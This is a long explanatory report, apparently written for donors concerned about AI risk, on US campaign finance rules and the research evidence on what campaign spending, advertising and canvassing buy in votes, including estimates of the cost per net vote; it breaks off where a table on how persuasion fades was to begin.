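# What Campaign Spending and Lobbying Buy: The Evidence for AI Safety Donors

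## How political money reaches elections and policy, and what a donor must compare

Private money enters American politics mainly by two routes, campaign spending and lobbying. Campaign spending pays for the advertising, staff and canvassing that candidates and outside groups use to seek votes. Lobbying spending pays people to press legislators and officials for particular policies. Political scientists have estimated the effects of campaign money since the 1970s, and usable figures for House races begin in 1972. Others have studied what lobbyists and contributors get for their money. Readers of this research now include donors who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want government to make one less likely.

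An AI safety donor with $3,500 could give it to a candidate for Congress who promises rules for AI developers, to a group that lobbies for those rules, or to a charity that does technical safety research. Only the gift to the charity is tax-deductible. To choose well, the donor needs to estimate how much the $3,500 would reduce the risk from AI if given to each recipient. The three estimates draw on very different evidence, and there is hardly any for some parts of them.

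### The legal vehicles

Donors can give most directly to a candidate's own campaign. In the last cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law (Stoetzer, *Contribution limits for 2025–2026*, 2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so a donor could give $7,000 to a candidate who ran in both. That limit applied through 3 November 2026. The FEC adjusts it for inflation only in odd-numbered years, so a new figure is due in 2027 (Stoetzer, 2025).

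A political action committee (PAC) can collect up to $5,000 a year from each person and give limited amounts to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) traces super PACs, which date from 2010, to a federal appeals court ruling that Congress may not cap contributions to groups that only spend independently. A super PAC can therefore accept contributions of any size, but it may not give to a candidate or plan its advertising with one. Some committees both give to candidates and spend independently, and the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* explains that they keep a separate bank account for each activity.

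A 501(c)(4) organisation is a nonprofit named after its section of the tax code. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, it may make lobbying its primary activity and do election work as long as that work stays secondary. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* reports that many people read "secondary" as less than half of the year's spending. These groups can also give to super PACs, and they do not have to name their donors publicly.

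A 501(c)(3) charity may not take part in election campaigns and may do only a little lobbying. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025) describes an optional numerical test that lets a charity spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying without paying a penalty tax, plus 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million a year, the limit is $250,000. Very few charities choose this test. The others must follow a vaguer rule that lobbying be "no substantial part" of what they do. Nonpartisan research and discussion of broad problems without reference to specific bills often do not count as lobbying, so a charity can do more policy work than these limits suggest.

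On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the caps on what a party may spend in coordination with its candidates. The decision does not change the limits on what an individual may give to a candidate or a party, according to the law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the court relied on the candidate limits in its reasoning. A gift to a party that the donor earmarks for a candidate counts towards the donor's limit for that candidate, and the court considered this rule, together with disclosure, enough protection against donors who might use a party as a conduit.

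### Two chains of effect

A gift to a candidate lowers risk only if four things happen. The money must win votes, the votes must change who holds the seat, the new member must change policy, and the policy must make AI less dangerous.

Money for lobbying bypasses the election. It buys meetings with legislators and their staff, or it buys pressure, such as an advertising campaign that prompts constituents to call. The access or pressure has to change a policy, and that change again has to reduce the risk. In practice the two routes overlap. A campaign contribution may get the donor a meeting as well as help a candidate win votes, and a super PAC known for punishing opponents could influence a legislator it never advertises against.

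Each step is uncertain, so a donor must multiply the probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gift raises a candidate's chance of winning by one in 5,000, and that the candidate, once in office, raises the chance of a good federal law by one in 50. The gift then has a one in 250,000 chance of producing the law. If the true figure for the second step is one in 500, that chance is ten times smaller, however precisely the donor has estimated the gift's effect on votes.

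Political scientists know far more about the early links in this chain than the late ones. They can count votes, but whether a given law would lower the risk from AI is a matter of judgement, and people who work on the question disagree. A donor choosing between a candidate and a lobbying group that back the same bill can partly ignore this disagreement, because both rely on that bill to lower the risk. The disagreement matters fully when the alternative is technical research, which affects the risk in a different way.

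### The value of a gift to a candidate

Small contributors to national campaigns seem to reason in much this way already. Gelman (2005), in *Why vote?*, points out that someone who sends $25 to a presidential candidate expects no favour in return and simply wants to raise that candidate's chance of winning. The same logic explains voting, in Gelman's account: the chance of deciding the result is tiny, but the benefit, if it comes, goes to the whole country. For a gift, the calculation is:

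Value of the gift = (rise in the candidate's chance of winning) × (value with the candidate in the seat − value with the likely alternative winner in the seat)

The first factor depends on how many net votes the money buys. A net vote is a one-vote improvement in the candidate's margin over the strongest rival. A campaign gains one net vote by bringing a new supporter to the polls and two by winning over a supporter of that rival. If each additional net vote costs $350 (another invented figure), $3,500 buys ten. Those ten change the result only if the race is extremely close. Suppose the candidate would otherwise have a 2% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes, with every margin in that range equally likely. Ten net votes then raise the chance of winning by 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000.

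The second factor, the difference between what the candidate and the rival would do in office, is easier to forget. A donor who admires a candidate tends to count everything the candidate would do. If having the candidate in the seat is worth 10 units on the donor's scale and having the rival there is worth 9, the gift buys a chance at one unit, so a donor who enters 10 in the formula overstates the value by a factor of ten. The difference can also be negative, if the rival would be the better legislator on the issue.

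Candidates in the same party's primary would probably vote the same way on most bills, including most AI bills. They differ in effort, such as whether they would draft a bill, hire staff who know the subject, or call in favours for it against the leadership's wishes. Those differences may be large, but they are hard to judge before the election. Money should have more influence in primaries than in general elections, because voters can't choose by party label, but the candidates' shared party also makes them more likely to agree.

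### The next dollar and the average dollar

This calculation must use the marginal cost per net vote, which is the cost when a donor adds money to what the campaign, its allies and its opponents will spend anyway. An added dollar can achieve much less than the average dollar, because a campaign's first advertisements introduce an unfamiliar candidate, while later ones reach people who have already seen the earlier ones.

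*The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (Jacobson 1990) illustrates how far the average effect of spending can exceed the effect of additional spending. Using data from 236 House races in 1978, it fits a curve in which a challenger's vote share rises with the logarithm of the challenger's spending. On the simplest version of that curve, a challenger who spends $500,000 instead of $5,000 gains about 17 percentage points, an average of 3.4 points per $100,000, but the next $100,000 adds only about 0.7 points. A donor who used the average to predict the effect of that next $100,000 would expect about five times too large a gain. These amounts are in 1978 dollars, and the curve may well overstate the effect of money, for reasons that come next.

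### The selection problem

The House candidate who spends more wins over 90% of the time, according to a Center for Responsive Politics count cited in LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*. But donors prefer candidates who have a chance, so some of the money goes to candidates who were likely to win anyway. This is called the selection problem. When a candidate's chances affect how much money they receive, comparing rich and poor campaigns mixes the effect of the money with the reasons donors gave it.

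For incumbents, the pattern is reversed. Jacobson reports that the more House incumbents spend, the lower their vote share and the greater their chance of losing. Incumbents raise more when a strong challenger threatens them, and strong challengers take votes, so he does not conclude that incumbents' advertisements drive voters away.

Two imaginary districts show both distortions at once. In both districts, each $100,000 moves half a percentage point of the vote towards whoever spends it.

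| | Safe district | Contested district |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's share if nobody spent anything | 30% | 45% |
| Challenger's spending | $100,000 | $900,000 |
| Incumbent's spending | $400,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Challenger's final share | 28.5% | 42.5% |
| Incumbent's final share | 71.5% | 57.5% |

An analyst who sees only spending and final vote shares would notice that the second challenger spent $800,000 more than the first and did 14 points better. That is 1.75 points per $100,000, three and a half times the true effect. The second incumbent spent $1 million more than the first and did 14 points worse, so the incumbent's spending appears to lose 1.4 points per $100,000 when it really gains half a point. These estimates are wrong because the challenger's strength attracted money and the incumbent raised more out of fear of losing.

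Statistical controls help only with factors that researchers can observe. When Jacobson controls for the challenger's spending, the incumbent's spending has a small positive association with the vote. He doubts that controls can ever fully isolate the effect of spending, because almost anything that sways voters will also sway contributors.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Observational comparisons like Jacobson's cover real campaigns at full scale and the offices that donors care about. Their weakness is selection, which the better studies try to avoid. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending*, looked only at House elections in which the same two candidates had met before, so that any lasting advantage of the person or the district cancels out. The estimated effect of challengers' spending was roughly a tenth of what earlier studies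 had found, which shows how much selection can matter. But the method doesn't remove selection entirely. A challenger whose prospects improved between the two contests would raise more money the second time and also win more votes, so the method would overstate the effect of the money.

In a natural experiment, an outside circumstance changes how much spending reaches certain voters, for reasons unrelated to the candidates' prospects. For example, when a television market crosses a state border, people on the far side see advertisements that the campaign never aimed at them. The result is reliable only if the circumstance is unrelated to anything else that affects the vote, and strictly speaking, it applies only to the places where that circumstance occurred.

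Randomised experiments remove the selection problem. Researchers randomly choose which households get a leaflet or which legislators' offices get a call, then compare the groups. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups is the effect of the treatment. But each trial is narrow, testing for example one leaflet in one election. Researchers can't randomly assign seats in Congress, so they can't use this method to study most of the later links in both chains.

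Single cases are weak evidence about average effects. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a candidate whom many donors concerned about catastrophic risks had supported, lost a congressional primary in Oregon. In the online discussion *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, one commenter rightly argued against changing one's mind over "one highly uncertain datapoint". Money that raises a candidate's chance of winning from 20% to 21% changes the result in one race out of a hundred on average, and in the other 99 the result is the same as it would have been without the money. Cases are more useful for showing how something happened, such as whether heavy outside spending drew hostile press coverage.

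Donors who cannot wait for better studies build their own models by multiplying a guess at the cost of a vote by a guess at how close the race will be. One such model, for the congressional campaign of New York legislator Alex Bores, estimated a cost of $85,000 per percentage point of win probability. A commenter under *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* used that figure to calculate that $3,500 would buy a little over 0.04 points. A model like this adds no new evidence about the effect of money, but it makes the assumptions explicit, so a sceptical donor can substitute a higher cost per net vote or a smaller difference between the candidates and see how much the answer changes.

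## Observational studies of campaign spending and votes

### The House regressions

Early regressions of votes on campaign spending seemed to imply that donors should support challengers. Jacobson (1978), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, analysed the House and Senate races of 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending affected the result much more than incumbents' spending did. Surveys from the same elections suggested that this was because voters knew the incumbent's name before the campaign began, while challengers had to spend money to become known.

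Selection could produce the same pattern even if both sides' money worked equally well. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued in 1988 that it had. They used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much a candidate spends but has no separate connection with the vote. They predicted each House incumbent's 1978 spending from what that incumbent had spent in 1976, then compared votes with the predicted spending instead of the actual figure. Some members raise a lot of money in every election, whoever runs against them, so the 1976 figure should reflect a member's habits and not the threat they faced in 1978.

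This correction greatly increased the estimated effect of incumbent spending. Jacobson's 1990 article compares the two sets of results, in 1978 dollars. In the ordinary regression, an extra $100,000 spent by the challenger was associated with a gain of 3.3 percentage points for the challenger, and an extra $100,000 spent by the incumbent with a loss of 0.2 points for the challenger. With the instrumental variable, the gain was 4.9 points and the loss was 4.5.

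Jacobson was not persuaded, because an incumbent may have spent heavily in 1976 to face a strong opponent, and a district that is hard to hold in one election is often hard to hold in the next. Spending in 1976 would then be related to the 1978 vote for reasons other than 1978 spending, and the method would fail. He cites Alan Abramowitz, who removed the influence of the earlier challenger and found that the effect of incumbents' spending became small and statistically insignificant. Jacobson also applied Green and Krasno's method to other elections, using a simpler measure of the challenger's experience.

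| Election | Points gained per $100,000 of challenger's spending | Points gained per $100,000 of incumbent's spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 1978 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 1980 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| 1984 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 1986 | 2.9 | 0.9 |

The two effects were close only in 1978, and chance could explain the incumbents' figures for 1984 and 1986. Green and Krasno's estimates also implied that an incumbent within three points of defeat could reach a safe 60% of the vote by spending about $180,000. Jacobson replied that incumbents who lost between 1978 and 1986 missed re-election by fewer than three points on average, and two-thirds of them had spent more than $180,000.

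He then used a 1986 poll that followed the same voters through the last six weeks of the campaign. Changes in their voting intentions depended far more on the challenger's spending than on the incumbent's. Comparing the same voters over time accounts for their initial views, but a challenger who is gaining support in October also finds it easier to raise money then.

In *Campaign Spending and Incumbency*, Erikson and Palfrey (1998) tested how estimates of spending's effect in House races of the 1970s and 1980s change under different plausible assumptions about how much the unobserved causes of the vote also influence spending. When they assumed even a modest influence, they found that incumbents' spending affected the vote. New spending seemed to have less effect for senior members, though the effects of spending accumulated over a career.

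Nobody in this debate found a convincing instrument for challenger spending. Green and Krasno tried the money challengers raised early in the campaign, but early donors also prefer candidates with good prospects. The estimates of 3 to 5 points per $100,000 for challengers are therefore best read as upper bounds.

### Rematches and rich candidates

Levitt avoided the need for an instrument by comparing repeat contests between the same candidates, and put the effect of challengers' spending at about a tenth of earlier estimates. Suppose a challenger wins 40% of the vote after spending $200,000 and 42% in a rematch after spending $600,000. Dividing the two-point gain by the extra $400,000 gives half a point per $100,000. A fuller calculation would also subtract the national swing between the two years. A tenth of the ordinary regression's 3.3 points would be about a third of a point per $100,000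 in 1978 dollars.

That estimate may be too low for a newcomer. Voters in a rematch still remember something of the challenger from the first campaign, so if money works mainly by making an unknown name familiar, it will have less effect the second time. Comparing changes also makes errors in the spending data matter more, which tends to push the estimate towards zero.

In 1998, Alan Gerber applied instrumental variables to Senate elections, using circumstances that affect a candidate's ability to raise funds, such as personal wealth. A rich challenger can fund a campaign whether or not the polls look good, so wealth should change spending without reflecting the candidate's chances. Gerber estimated that a dollar had about the same effect for incumbents and challengers, and that the incumbent's spending advantage in an average Senate race raised the incumbent's vote share by 6%. He concluded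 that many more incumbents could lose if spending were equal.

Gerber's estimate relies on a weak assumption that wealth wins votes only through spending. A millionaire who built a well-known company may be a better candidate than a typical challenger, or may choose to run only when the seat looks winnable. Either would make spending seem more effective than it is. Even so, Gerber's result is a reason to doubt that incumbents' spending is wasted.

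Some researchers still defend the large effects. Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen (2016), in *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections*, plotted money against major-party votes in all House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014 and found that straight lines fit the relation well. But the relation would also be a straight line if donors gave in proportion to a candidate's support. Ferguson and his colleagues try to address this with a latent instrumental variable, a method that uses statistical patterns in the data to infer the part of spending unrelated to popularity. The method needs no outside event, such as a rich candidate's cheque, but its results depend on statistical assumptions that are difficult to check.

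### Neighbouring counties that see different advertisements

Television gives researchers a better source of accidental variation. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, uses a map that assigns almost every American county to one media market, and cable companies must carry that market's local stations. Campaigns buy advertising by market, so two neighbouring counties can see very different amounts of it because a market border runs between them.

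Spenkuch and Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used these borders to study the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. They first paired adjacent counties in the same state that belong to different markets, such as Fayette and Shelby counties in Illinois. Both are rural, with about 22,000 residents and similar incomes. But Fayette belongs to the St. Louis market, which also serves Missouri, a battleground in 2008. In the 60 days before that election, St. Louis stations broadcast thousands of presidential advertisements, while stations in Shelby's market broadcast fewer than twenty.

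Border counties hold on average only about 5% of their market's population, so a campaign is unlikely to buy more advertising because of what is happening in one of them. That is the central assumption of the design. It still allows for permanent differences between neighbours, since Spenkuch and Toniatti compare how each county departs from its own average. In words, their model is:

Democratic margin in a county in one year = the county's usual margin + the swing it shares with its neighbour that year + (effect of one advertisement × Democratic advantage in advertisements seen) + other measured changes + chance

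Suppose county A usually votes four points more Democratic than county B. One year, viewers in A see 42 more Democratic advertisements than usual, viewers in B see their usual number, and the voting gap grows to five points. In the model, the extra point is the effect of the 42 advertisements. The real data contain 5,924 such comparisons, and audience figures from the ratings company Nielsen show how many advertisements the average adult saw.

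In the raw data, turnout was about 0.2 percentage points higher where there were ten more advertisements per adult. This difference almost disappeared between neighbours, which suggests that campaigns advertise where people are likely to vote anyway. The effect on the candidates' margin remained. When the average adult saw about 21 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin improved by roughly half a percentage point. This is a quarter-point change in vote share, because one candidate's share rises as the other's falls.

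Spenkuch and Toniatti tested the assumption in two ways. Local characteristics explained less than 1% of the differences in advertising between neighbouring counties, and future advertising did not predict present results, as it would if campaigns advertised more in counties already moving their way. Their estimate has nevertheless fallen. In a 2015 draft, *Political Advertising and Election Outcomes*, which covered only 2004 and 2008, they estimated the effect at 0.6 to 1.8 points of margin, depending on the specification.

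The estimate could also be too low, because some households near a border pick up the neighbouring market's stations by antenna, which makes the real difference in what people see smaller than the recorded one. If 5% of households do this, the true effect is about 1.1 times the estimate, and if 20% do, it is about 1.7 times. Border counties are poorer and less populous than the rest of the country. Advertising had almost twice the effect in counties with fewer college graduates, so the average for border counties may overstate the effect in a big city.

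### Advertising below the presidency

Few donors concerned with AI policy will try to influence a presidential general election. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw 2022) extended the border design to the offices these donors are more likely to consider. Its data cover over 4,500 general-election races from 2000 to 2018: five presidential elections, 331 Senate races, 226 for governor, 3,859 for the House and 237 for state attorney general or treasurer. For each county, the researchers counted how many more times broadcast stations aired advertisements for the Democrat than for the Republican in the last 64 days of the campaign. The count included advertisements from parties and outside groups.

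Their presidential results show how much of a raw correlation can come from selection. With controls only for the year, an advantage of 100 airings was associated with a two-party vote share 0.158 percentage points higher. The estimate fell to 0.043 once they accounted for each county's usual partisanship, and to 0.027 when they compared counties within the same state and year. The border comparison gave 0.018, about a ninth of the first estimate.

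For the other offices, Sides and colleagues ran two analyses. The first used all counties with advertising data and adjusted for each county's usual vote and the state's swing that year (or the district's, for the House). The second used only neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a media market border. They consider the border analysis more rigorous, but it leaves out most big cities.

| Office | Points of vote share per 100-airing advantage, all counties | Same, border counties | Border estimate relative to president |
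|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.027 | 0.018 | 1 |
| Senate | 0.055 | 0.038 | 2.1 |
| Governor | 0.087 | 0.055 | 3.1 |
| House | 0.091 | 0.084 | 4.7 |
| Attorney general | 0.260 | 0.192 | 10.7 |
| Treasurer | 0.337 | 0.352 | 19.6 |

They summarise the effect as two to four times the presidential effect in races for Senate, House and governor, and 10 to 19 times in the other statewide races. The House estimate from border counties is slightly above the two-to-four range. The two analyses agree well for the House and treasurers, and differ by about a third for the Senate and governors.

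Each airing of an ad has more effect in a small race, but small races have far fewer airings. Sides and colleagues calculated what would happen if a party went from an unusually large disadvantage in advertising to an equally unusual advantage (three standard deviations either side of the average). Its vote share would rise by about 0.5 percentage points in a presidential race, 0.9 in a House race, 1 in a Senate race and 1.6 in a race for attorney general. Even a change this extreme would therefore decide only close elections.

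The estimates cover broadcast television in general elections. They leave out primaries and online advertising, which has grown since. *Estimating the persuasive effects of advertising in presidential primary elections* (Bird and Peress, 2025) suggests that advertising has a much larger effect in primaries than in general elections. In its online appendix's model of the 2000 Democratic contest, ten more positive advertisements per viewer add about 1.5 points to either candidate's share.

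### Changing minds or changing who votes

Where a donor should expect an advertisement to work depends on how it affects votes. If it persuades people by telling them something new, it should have the largest effect in races where voters know little about the candidates. If it mainly brings a party's supporters to the polls, the effect should be similar for every office, because those supporters will also vote for the rest of the ticket.

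The differences between offices already favour persuasion as the explanation, and Sides and colleagues add survey evidence. On average, 15% of respondents could not place a presidential candidate on a scale from liberal to conservative, compared with 37% for Senate candidates and 47% for House candidates. Advertising was associated with fewer of these "don't know" answers, much more so in congressional races than in presidential ones. It was also associated with warmer feelings towards the Senate and House candidates who advertised more, but there was no detectable association for presidential candidates in the same surveys. These are correlations between what people saw and what they thought, so they are weaker evidence than the election results.

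Official turnout records are consistent with this. In the border counties, Sides and colleagues found no relation between a party's advertising advantage and how many of its supporters voted. Advertisements for one office also did not help the party's candidates for other offices.

Spenkuch and Toniatti reached nearly the opposite conclusion about presidential races. They used individual voter records to compare registered Democrats and Republicans living close to either side of a market border. On the side with fewer Democratic advertisements, Democrats were five to six points less likely to vote than Republicans. On the other side, where the average adult saw about twenty more Democratic advertisements, the gap was almost two points smaller. Their statistical estimates centre on a reduction in the gap of about 0.8 points for every ten advertisements.

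They then checked whether this was enough to explain the effect on votes. If each party's supporters make up a third of adults and 80% of them vote for their own candidate, an additional Democrat at the polls improves the Democratic margin by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes on average. Multiplying 0.6 by one third and by 0.8 points gives a change in margin of 0.16 points of all adults per ten advertisements, close to the 0.165 they had estimated directly.

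Both findings may be true. Almost everyone has an opinion of the presidential candidates by October, so advertising can do little except encourage or discourage turnout among people who have already chosen a side. It can persuade many more voters when half of them don't know who a House candidate is. Turnout effects alone could not easily explain why an airing has over four times as much effect in a House race as in a presidential race. Donors to congressional candidates should therefore give more weight to the persuasion account and expect the largest returns where the candidate is least known.

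### Does the next advertisement do less?

Jacobson found that the returns to House challengers' spending diminish quickly as spending grows. The television studies found little such decline. Sides and colleagues report in an appendix that a party's vote share rises roughly linearly with its advertising advantage, and that returns diminish only at very high levels of advertising, where more airings still almost always brought some additional votes. Spenkuch and Toniatti also found roughly constant returns in presidential races.

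Jacobson's curve covers campaigns at every level of funding, including those with almost no money, where the first dollars pay for an office and a first leaflet, whereas the television studies compare parties' advertising advantages in races where both sides are typically on the air. A competitive Senate candidate's spending is probably on the straight part of the curve, so a donor can use the average cost of a vote from advertising as a fair guide to the marginal cost.

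But that line describes advertising advantage, and Sides and colleagues note that the two sides usually match each other's advertising. If one side buys $1 million of advertising and the other side's donors respond by giving $500,000 they would otherwise have kept, the purchase produces only half the advantage. The estimated effect of an airing does not include that response.

### Spending limits and elections abroad

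Changes in spending limits offer another way to address selection bias, since a legislature or court changes what candidates may spend everywhere at once. Milyo (2013) criticizes political scientists in *Campaign Spending and Electoral Competition* for focusing too much on the statistical problems of spending regressions and too little on how regulations affect competition.

The Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Buckley v. Valeo* ended limits on campaign spending in state elections in 26 US states. Estimates suggest that the decision increased Republicans' vote shares in races for governor and state legislature in those states. More Republicans and fewer Democrats ran for office. In Brazil, a reform set new spending limits for mayoral campaigns, using a formula that made the limits much stricter in some towns than in others. *Money and Politics*, by Avis, Ferraz, Finan and colleagues, found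 that stricter limits brought in more candidates and made incumbent mayors less likely to be reelected.

Such results confirm that money affects who wins, but they are little help in estimating what a vote costs a donor. A spending limit changes every candidate's spending and who decides to run, whereas a donor adds money to one campaign after the candidates have entered.

*The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, by Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte, finds that candidates who spent more per voter in French and British parliamentary elections between 1993 and 2017 won larger vote shares, with much smaller returns for extreme parties than for mainstream ones. The price of a vote in those countries does not carry over to the United States, because both ban paid political advertising on television and cap candidates' spending. A typical campaign there is therefore at a much earlier point on the curve relating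 spending to votes than an American one.

### Cost per net vote

The American results below are in the same unit and adjusted for inflation so that they can be compared. The adjustment assumes that prices in 2026 are about 5 times those of 1978, 1.5 times those of 2008 and 1.4 times those of 2016. It also assumes that advertising prices have risen with prices in general, which may be wrong in crowded markets.

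Spenkuch and Toniatti estimate that television advertisements in the 2008 presidential race affected about 2.2 million voting decisions. The two campaigns spent $366 million on them, or about $170 per decision. This is close to the cost per net vote, because the study measures the effect on the difference between the candidates' votes. In 2026 dollars, it is 170 × 1.5 = $255.

Sides and colleagues put the cost per vote at about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor, at 2016 advertising prices. It is unclear whether these are net votes. They calculate from vote shares, and a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two, which would halve the cost per net vote. But they write that 27,000 extra votes would have tipped five states in 2016, and they do not list Pennsylvania, which Donald Trump won by about 44,000. If each extra vote changed the margin by two,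 27,000 would have tipped Pennsylvania as well, which suggests that they are counting net votes. It is safest to keep both readings, which give a range of $100 to $200 per net vote for the Senate, or $140 to $280 in 2026 dollars.

They give no such figure for the House, but their results allow a rough estimate. Campaigns paid over $2.75 billion for over 4.25 million airings in 2015–16, or about $650 each, so 100 airings cost about $65,000. In a district with 300,000 votes, the border estimate of 0.084 points is 252 votes, or 504 net votes. That is about $130 per net vote, or $180 in 2026 dollars. This assumes an average price and a market that covers the whole district. In the New York market, a House candidate pays to reach millions of people in other districts, so the cost could be many times higher.

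The older House regressions give a much wider range of costs per net vote. At the ordinary regression's estimate of 3.3 points per $100,000, and assuming 130,000 votes in a district in 1978, $100,000 buys 4,290 votes, or 8,580 net votes, at $12 each. If the true effect is a tenth of that, as Levitt's study of rematches suggests, each net vote costs $117.

| Race and source | Cost per net vote at the time | In 2026 dollars |
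|---|---|---|
| President 2008, Spenkuch and Toniatti | $170 | $255 |
| President 2016, Sides and colleagues | $183–365 | $255–510 |
| Senate 2016, Sides and colleagues | $100–200 | $140–280 |
| Governor 2016, Sides and colleagues | $63–125 | $88–175 |
| House 2016, derived from Sides and colleagues | $130 | $180 |
| House challenger 1978, ordinary regression | $12 | $60 |
| House challenger 1978, reduced to a tenth after Levitt | $117 | $585 |

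The $60 estimate is the least reliable because it doesn't really correct for selection. The television estimates handle selection best, and for Congress they range from $140 to $280 per net vote. At those prices, a $3,500 donation buys 12 to 25 net votes in a general election.

A gift may do worse than that, depending on how the campaign spends it. A typical congressional campaign spends about 45% of its budget on television. If it divides a new gift the same way and the other 55% wins no votes, the cost per net vote more than doubles. It is plausible that the rest wins no votes, because field experiments on canvassing and mail in general elections found persuasive effects close to zero. The same gift buys less airtime if it goes to a super PAC, because federal law entitles candidates, but not outside groups, to a station's lowest rates in the 60 days before a general election.

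## Randomised experiments on persuasion and turnout in general elections

The television studies assume that neighbouring counties would have voted alike if they had seen the same advertising. A field experiment does not need that assumption, because researchers randomly choose which voters a real campaign will contact. Most of these experiments in general elections have found no detectable effect on which candidate people choose, but they have found that contact can get more people to vote.

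### How a field experiment works

Researchers randomly pick a control group from the list of voters a campaign wants to reach, and the campaign does not contact that group. Turnout is easy to measure because public records show who voted. The ballot is secret, so researchers have to measure persuasion by surveying people or by randomising whole precincts, the small areas for which officials report results. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised precincts to test digital advertisements that were shown more than 1.1 million times, and found only a small effect on the Democratic vote share.

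Canvassers miss many of the people on their list. Suppose they speak to a quarter of the people on the list, and support for the candidate ends up 0.5 percentage points higher across the whole list than in the control group. If only the conversations could have changed votes, that quarter accounts for the whole difference, so the average effect of a conversation is 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 2 percentage points. Researchers usually report this larger figure, the effect on people the campaign reached.

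In a more precise design, canvassers visit both groups. They discuss the candidates with one group and an unrelated topic with the other, and researchers compare only the people who answered the door.

### Contact in the last two months

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments and a few natural experiments, and added nine studies of their own. The earlier work includes 29 estimates of the effect of campaign contact within two months of a general election, by canvassing, phone, mail, leaflets, television or online advertising. In the 2017 manuscript, the average effect is 0.13 percentage points of vote share (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). The published article restates this result as a best guess that contact persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure Kalla and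 Broockman think the evidence allows is one in 175.

Most of the precision in the average of all 29 estimates comes from a single mail experiment, which found an effect of 0.01 points. Its interval, from −0.48 to 0.50, is almost as narrow as the interval for the full set. The precision-weighted average of the other 28 estimates is about 0.4 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 1.2. The evidence that persuasion is close to zero is therefore much stronger for mail than for other kinds of contact.

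The evidence was weakest for personal contact. Earlier studies of canvassing and phone calls near election day had an average effect of −2 points with a standard error of 1.7, so a modest gain or a large loss remained possible. Kalla and Broockman therefore partnered with Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO union federation, on seven randomised experiments and two studies that tracked the opinions of contacted and uncontacted voters over time.

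For the experiments, Working America recruited voters by mail for an online survey. The survey had dozens of questions so that voters would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then asked each voter in the treatment group which issue mattered most to them, and explained the candidates' records on it. In follow-up surveys, voters said how they would vote and what they thought of the candidates.

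The experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about a quarter of a point against the endorsed candidates, with a standard error of about one point. When Kalla and Broockman added their late-campaign results to the earlier ones, the average effect of personal contact was 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. For mail, leaflets, television and online advertising it was 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83.

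Poor canvassing is unlikely to explain these results. The same organisation raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly two points in 2016 and had won over many voters in a mayoral primary the year before. Voters were not tired of canvassers either, since the vast majority had received no other such visit.

### Party labels and competing messages

Kalla and Broockman attribute the small effects to the difficulty of changing votes either by telling voters something new or by making them give more weight to something they already know. Near a general election, news coverage has already offered most of the information in a leaflet, and voters who have not absorbed it by then are unlikely to learn it from the leaflet. Most people can also tell how to vote from the party label, because fewer and fewer Americans hold views that conflict with their party's. Drawing attention to one issue does little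 when the other side is drawing attention to different ones.

This account predicts that contact will work better when there is no party label, as in primaries and ballot measures, and Kalla and Broockman did find clear effects there. It also predicts that contact early in a general election campaign will work at first, but that its effect will wear off.

Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small?*, tested another possible reason for the small effects, that partisans ignore information that goes against their side. They ran four survey experiments during the 2020 presidential election, in which 113,742 people saw some of 291 messages. Voters were moved more by information about the candidate they knew less about. We would expect this if voters update their opinions but usually have little left to learn, and not if they are blindly loyal. A donor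 can therefore hope for larger effects from supporting an unknown House challenger than from supporting a famous senator, even with party labels on the ballot.

Three late campaigns did seem to persuade voters. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group used a survey to find voters who shared its position, many of whom did not realise that the Republican senator's support for it was inconsistent. The group mailed only these people, and the senator's opponent gained 3.9 points among them. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America's flyers attacked the Republican governor over an unpopular law on transgender people's use of bathrooms. An experiment suggested that the flyers won votes among black voters and lost them among white voters, so the organisation removed many white voters from its list. It also changed its list in Ohio after an early experiment, and later canvassing there appeared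 to help the Democratic presidential candidate.

The gains from such targeting could be large. Kalla and Broockman's *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters About Candidates* reports that it produced 5.6 more votes per 100 presidential conversations in one state than polls and intuition would have, and 9.3 votes per 100 in a Senate race in another. The two results from 2016 come from comparisons over time, not randomised experiments, and Kalla and Broockman warn in the journal article that all three cases could be flukes. Each campaign also had an unusual opponent and spent heavily to find the right voters. A group that wanted to defeat a legislator over AI policy would need to find a position the legislator holds that many of the legislator's supporters don't know about and would dislike, and a way to identify those supporters.

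### How fast persuasion fades

Four experiments in general elections measured the effect of early contact twice, and three of them also allow a comparison with the same kind of contact close to the election. Kalla and Broockman's estimates, in percentage points, are:

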